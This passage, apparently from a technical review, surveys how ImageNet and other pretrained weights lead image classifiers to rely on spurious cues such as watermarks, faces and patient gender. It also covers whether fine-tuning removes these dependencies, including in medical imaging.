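The researchers applied this to ResNet-50s trained from ImageNet weights and from random weights. One pattern led to pictures with yellow birds or yellow objects, and another to landbirds with human faces in the background. They then pasted yellow squares or faces onto the test images and averaged the change in confidence over 500 networks for each procedure:

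| Inserted cue | Change in confidence in "landbird", from scratch | Change in confidence in "landbird", pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | +12 points | −4 points |
| Human face | −1 point | +4 points |

The paper also reports smaller effects for the same cues, of +9 and −2 points for yellow and 0 and +3 points for faces. The size of the inserted patch probably explains the difference, since larger patches had larger effects. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 also responded to faces but not to yellow, so the pattern isn't specific to one size of network.

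The dependence on faces probably comes from both ImageNet and Waterbirds. A network can learn to detect faces during pretraining, because many ImageNet pictures include people, and the researchers cut the roughly 300 faces they inserted from ImageNet's validation pictures. But the link between faces and landbirds must come from Waterbirds, because the network gets a new last layer for that task. Accordingly, Waterbirds training images with faces strongly affected how pretrained networks classified test images with faces, but had little effect on networks trained from scratch. ImageNet weights seem to have made it easier for networks to use a cue that was already in Waterbirds.

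The face effect is small compared with the overall benefit of pretraining in the same experiment. Worst-group accuracy was 5.7% for networks trained from scratch and 63.9% for pretrained ones. This comparison is more reliable than one across papers, although the two procedures used different learning rates. Overall test accuracy also rose, from 63.6% to 89.1%, so much of the gain may come from better recognition of birds.

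### Cues in ImageNet itself

Pretraining can also teach a network to rely on cues that are spurious in ImageNet. Li, Evtimov and colleagues describe one in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, for the class "carton" (cardboard boxes). Many of the class's training pictures have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set have the watermark, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

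To test how much networks rely on the watermark, Li and colleagues added a similar one to every validation picture. These are some of the results for networks trained only on ImageNet-1k:

| Network | Accuracy without watermark | Drop with watermark | Gain on carton pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 26.7 points | 40 points |
| RegNet, another convolutional network | 80.8% | 14.1 points | 32 points |
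| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | 8.7 points | 34 points |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | 6.2 points | 34 points |

The overall drop in accuracy overstates reliance on the watermark. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by 7.6 points, far less than the 26.7-point drop in accuracy. Much of the drop probably comes from the watermark covering or distorting the object. The gain on carton pictures is better evidence, because the watermark should make a carton harder to recognise if the network ignores it. By that measure, the transformers relied on the watermark about as much as the convolutional networks.

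The carton watermark is one of many such cues. To find others, *Spurious Features Everywhere* analysed how the features of a trained network vary among pictures of the same class. A person then inspected the ten most promising patterns in each class and marked those that showed something other than the object. After a second person checked the marks, 322 cues in 233 of the 1,000 classes remained.

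One cue for hummingbirds is a bird feeder, which is clearly visible in about 15% of the class's training pictures. Several ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without birds as hummingbirds, and even did so when there were bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. They also answered "freight car" in response to graffiti and "koala" in response to eucalyptus leaves.

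For the comparison of pretraining sets described earlier, the researchers collected 75 pictures for each of 100 cues. These are some of the AUC scores for telling pictures of the object from pictures of the cue alone:

| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

A likely reason for the improvement is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has to learn to tell feeders from hummingbirds. The scores may exaggerate how often these cues mislead networks, because the researchers kept only pictures that at least two of four ImageNet classifiers had mislabelled.

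In both sets of tests, networks have to recognise ImageNet's own classes. The tests show that the weights contain these associations, but a network fine-tuned for another task has a new last layer and may no longer use them.

### Whether the cues survive fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested whether cues from ImageNet carry over to a new task. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then overlaid the test pictures with a chain-link pattern, which ImageNet networks associate with fences, a class CIFAR-10 lacks. The predictions of a network trained from scratch remained spread almost evenly over the ten classes, but those of the pretrained network shifted heavily towards particular classes. This happened whether they fine-tuned all layers or only the last one.

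A yellow ball and a hat had similar effects. The chain-link pattern also affected networks fine-tuned to recognise birds, flowers, food or scenes. The experiment included networks trained from scratch, so it is direct evidence that ImageNet weights can make a network depend on a spurious cue. It doesn't show how often this would cause mistakes in practice, because the researchers put the pattern on every test picture.

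Salman and colleagues explain the result with a property of linear classifiers that Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use in their theorem. Fine-tuning doesn't change the weights in directions in which the training inputs don't vary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat these unchanged weights as a way for pretraining to help with unfamiliar images, but the weights can do harm if they encode a spurious cue.

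Salman and colleagues also planted a cue so that they could control it more precisely. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and fine-tuned it on target datasets without the square. They then measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified test picture made the network misclassify it. Because a square can also cause mistakes by hiding part of the object, they compared this rate with that of a network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

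The planted cue caused extra mistakes on every target dataset when only the last layer was trained. Fine-tuning all layers weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, other architectures were more robust than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning, so the main results may overstate how much of a planted cue usually survives. Marking more dogs with the square in the source data made the source network more sensitive to it, but sensitivity after fine-tuning showed no clear trend. A cue can therefore survive even if it was rare in the pretraining data.

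The researchers then added the square at random to pictures from all classes of the target data, so that it appeared in fine-tuning but did not predict the class. Full fine-tuning now removed the model's dependence on the square. Training only the last layer did not fully remove it, which may be a limitation of last-layer retraining.

### Inherited cues in photographs of people and animals

A yellow square is easy to detect and unlike most cues in photographs. Salman and colleagues therefore built two source datasets with more natural cues.

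In one experiment, researchers pretrained a network on photographs of cats and dogs in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 photographs of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. The network remained highly sensitive to people in the test photographs, whether the researchers fine-tuned all layers or only the last one.

The second used CelebA faces, with age as the label. In the source data, 80% of the old faces were men's and 80% of the young faces were women's. The target data contained 10,000 faces, with equal numbers of old and young people within each gender, and came in three versions: only women, 80% women, and equal numbers of women and men. In all three, even after full fine-tuning, the network was more sensitive to gender than one whose source data had no link between age and gender.

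The CelebA result is stronger evidence of lasting bias than the cat-and-dog result. The cat-and-dog target data contained no people, so fine-tuning couldn't teach the network that people are irrelevant. In CelebA, the bias survived even though the target data had equal numbers of women and men in both age groups, which gave the network evidence that gender doesn't predict age.

### When the fine-tuning data outweigh the weights

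Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that networks can inherit biases, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data remove much of this bias.

They first trained a ResNet-50 to classify the gender of CelebA faces, as an extreme case of a biased starting point. For comparison, they trained three others, one each to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images for each. They measured bias as the difference between the false positive rates for women and men. The false positive rate is how often a network reports an attribute that a face doesn't have.

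Starting from the gender network increased bias for four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. For the other seven, it was no worse than the most biased of the three comparison networks. Wang and Russakovsky identified three conditions that made inherited bias more likely:

- The attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, so relying on gender was useful.
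- Gender was easy to recognise compared with the attribute. To measure this, they trained networks on data in which gender and the attribute always agreed and checked which of the two the networks learned better.
- There were few fine-tuning images. For earrings, the gender network and a comparison network became about equally biased after roughly 512 images. For bags under the eyes, this took about 4,096.

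The first two conditions had statistically significant effects, but the estimates are imprecise because they come from only 22 combinations of attribute and correlation. People usually choose pretrained weights because they have little data of their own, so the third condition may matter most in practice.

When data were limited, networks trained from scratch were less biased than either kind of pretrained network, but also less accurate. With all of the roughly 130,000 training images, accuracy and bias were about the same for all three starting points. The from-scratch networks may have looked less biased on small datasets only because they had learned little.

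### Changing the fine-tuning data

In a second experiment, Wang and Russakovsky used weights that practitioners actually use, including weights from ImageNet and from Places, a collection of scenes. They also used weights from SimCLR and MoCo, two methods that pretrain networks without labels. They kept the test data fixed and varied how strongly the attribute correlated with gender in 1,024 fine-tuning images.

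In one task, men made up 80% of the people with bags under their eyes in the test data. These are the results for MoCo weights when the share of men in the fine-tuning data was the same or lower:

| Men among training faces with bags under the eyes | AUC | Excess false positive rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 70% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 60% | 0.85 | 5 points |

Lowering the share by ten percentage points cut the bias by about two fifths without reducing AUC. Giving more weight to existing images, instead of collecting new ones, had a smaller effect, reducing the difference from 45 points to 34 at a weighted share of 70% and to 17 at 60%. With only 128 fine-tuning images, larger changes were needed.

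The approach also worked on photographs of everyday objects. In one test, a network pretrained on Places learned to recognise chairs from fine-tuning data that initially linked chairs with men. Changing that data almost eliminated the difference in the network's results between men and women, and its AUC stayed at 0.84.

This experiment shows that better data can reduce a fine-tuned network's total bias, but it doesn't isolate the part inherited from pretraining. In the original fine-tuning data, most faces with bags under their eyes were men's, so a network with neutral starting weights could have learned the same bias. Reducing that correlation weakens this source of bias and may also counteract the bias inherited from pretraining.

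### Where the two studies agree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. Freezing explains part of the difference, but it also matters whether the cue appears in the fine-tuning data and whether it still predicts the label there.

| The cue in the fine-tuning data | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
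| Absent | Dependence remains | Dependence often remains, but is weaker for the planted square |
| Present, but doesn't predict the label | Dependence remains, at least partly | Disappears for the planted square, remains for gender in the age task |
| Present and predicts the label | Not tested | Inherited bias for some attributes, which fades with more data |

The first two rows come from Salman and colleagues and the third from Wang and Russakovsky, whose fine-tuning data always included both women and men. The studies agree on most points. Fine-tuning most easily removes a dependence on a cue inherited from pretraining when it changes all layers and the fine-tuning data has enough images that show the cue is useless.

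Gender in the age task is the main exception. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 balanced faces, more than twice the roughly 4,096 that were enough for bags under the eyes, and some dependence on gender remained. They fine-tuned all layers, so frozen layers can't explain the remaining dependence.

One possible reason is that their source and target tasks were the same. The pretrained network could already classify many of the target faces by age, so fine-tuning had fewer errors to correct. Training settings could also matter. Wang and Russakovsky searched 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for the best validation result, while Salman and colleagues list a single setting for their CelebA networks. A different learning rate might have moved their networks further from the biased weights.

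Correcting the fine-tuning data also requires knowing which cue to correct. Someone who suspects that gender is a spurious cue can balance the data by gender, but few people building a bird classifier would think to check for faces or chain-link fences. If such a cue is absent from the fine-tuning data, collecting more of the same data won't help.

### Medical images

Medical images look very different from ImageNet's photographs, so ImageNet weights are less likely to supply the core feature, such as the appearance of a lung mass. But they may still make it easy to detect letters, edges or fine texture. Besides the CT images described earlier, Juodelyte and colleagues tested two small sets of chest X-rays, which RadImageNet, the collection of medical images, does not include.

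One X-ray set had 248 images for training and validation, with a lung mass as the label. The other had 400, with a partly collapsed lung as the label and the patient's gender as the cue. On test images drawn like the training data, networks with ImageNet and RadImageNet weights had similar AUC. The differences appeared on the shifted test set:

| Cue | Chest X-rays | CT images |
|---|---|---|
| Small tag with letters | ImageNet fell more | ImageNet fell to 0.02, RadImageNet to 0.22 |
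| Slight smoothing | ImageNet fell more | ImageNet fell to 0.01, RadImageNet to 0.60 |
| Faint noise | Both fell by similar amounts | ImageNet fell more |
| Patient's gender | ImageNet lower by 0.12 on average | Not tested |

Gender is the most realistic of these cues because it occurs naturally in the images. The gap for gender was smaller than for the artificial cues, but statistically significant. The detailed results are for ResNet-50, but three other convolutional networks, including DenseNet-121, behaved similarly.

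The noise results suggest that weights pretrained on medical images help most when those images resemble the target images. Pretraining on RadImageNet protected networks from noise in CT images but not in X-rays, which RadImageNet doesn't contain. The noise also differs, appearing as streaks in CT images and as random grain in X-rays.

This comparison is between two kinds of pretraining, so it can't show by itself that ImageNet weights are worse than no pretraining. Networks trained from scratch declined about as much on the CT images, so the result is better evidence that ImageNet weights failed to protect the networks from spurious cues than that they added a dependence on them.

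One result suggests that the weights themselves had an effect. When no training image was smoothed, the network with ImageNet weights had an AUC of only 0.70 on a CT test set in which every image without a mass was smoothed, while the network with RadImageNet weights had 0.83. With tags instead of smoothing, the ImageNet network's AUC was 0.84. It had not been trained on either cue, so it seems to have been sensitive to the loss of fine detail from the start.

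Training length could also explain some of the difference between the two sets of weights. Networks with RadImageNet weights trained for an average of 141 passes through the data, compared with 72 for those with ImageNet weights.

Medical classifiers can also learn strong shortcuts without ImageNet weights. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The patient's sex matched the label in 95% of the training images. AUC was 79% on test images where sex did not predict the label, but only 46% when the correlation was reversed. Sampling the rarer combinations of sex and label more often during training raised AUC on the reversed test images to 84%.

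Müller and Berens did not test pretrained weights, so we can't tell from their result whether ImageNet pretraining would have made the problem better or worse. They also trained the network to predict the patient's sex as a second task, which may have made this cue easier to use.

### Fine detail as a possible explanation

Lu and colleagues propose that ImageNet weights make networks sensitive to fine detail, and that medical images often contain spurious cues in their fine detail. They tested this with noise in CT images and smoothing in MR images of knees.

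An image can be split into patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine detail. To find out which frequencies a network responds to, the researchers calculated how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's loss. This gives a map the size of the image. They then computed

P(ω) = ∫ |F(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ

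where F is the map's Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each frequency in each direction. The integral adds up all directions φ, so P(ω) measures how strongly the network responds to detail of frequency ω.

ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet responded most to medium and high frequencies, while those pretrained on RadImageNet responded more to low ones. This difference largely remained after fine-tuning, probably because the early layers changed little. The noise and smoothing cues also lay mostly in the medium and high frequencies, which may be why networks with ImageNet weights learned them so readily.

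The match between the two curves could be a coincidence, so Lu and colleagues also changed the pretraining images. They removed high frequencies from the ImageNet images and gave all frequencies equal strength in the RadImageNet images. The ImageNet weights became about as robust as the original RadImageNet weights, or more so, and the RadImageNet weights lost their advantage. Both results are consistent with the explanation.

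The RadImageNet half of the experiment is easier to interpret. Without fine detail, a network can't distinguish many of ImageNet's classes, so the researchers merged all 1,000 into three: living things, artifacts and everything else. The ImageNet weights could therefore have improved because of the simpler task as well as the missing detail.

The experiment also covers only cues that change an image's fine detail, so it doesn't explain the results for tags or gender. For the tag, Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that networks learn to detect letters from ImageNet because letters help identify classes such as computer keyboards. In RadImageNet, letters aren't consistently associated with particular labels, so relying on them helps networks less.
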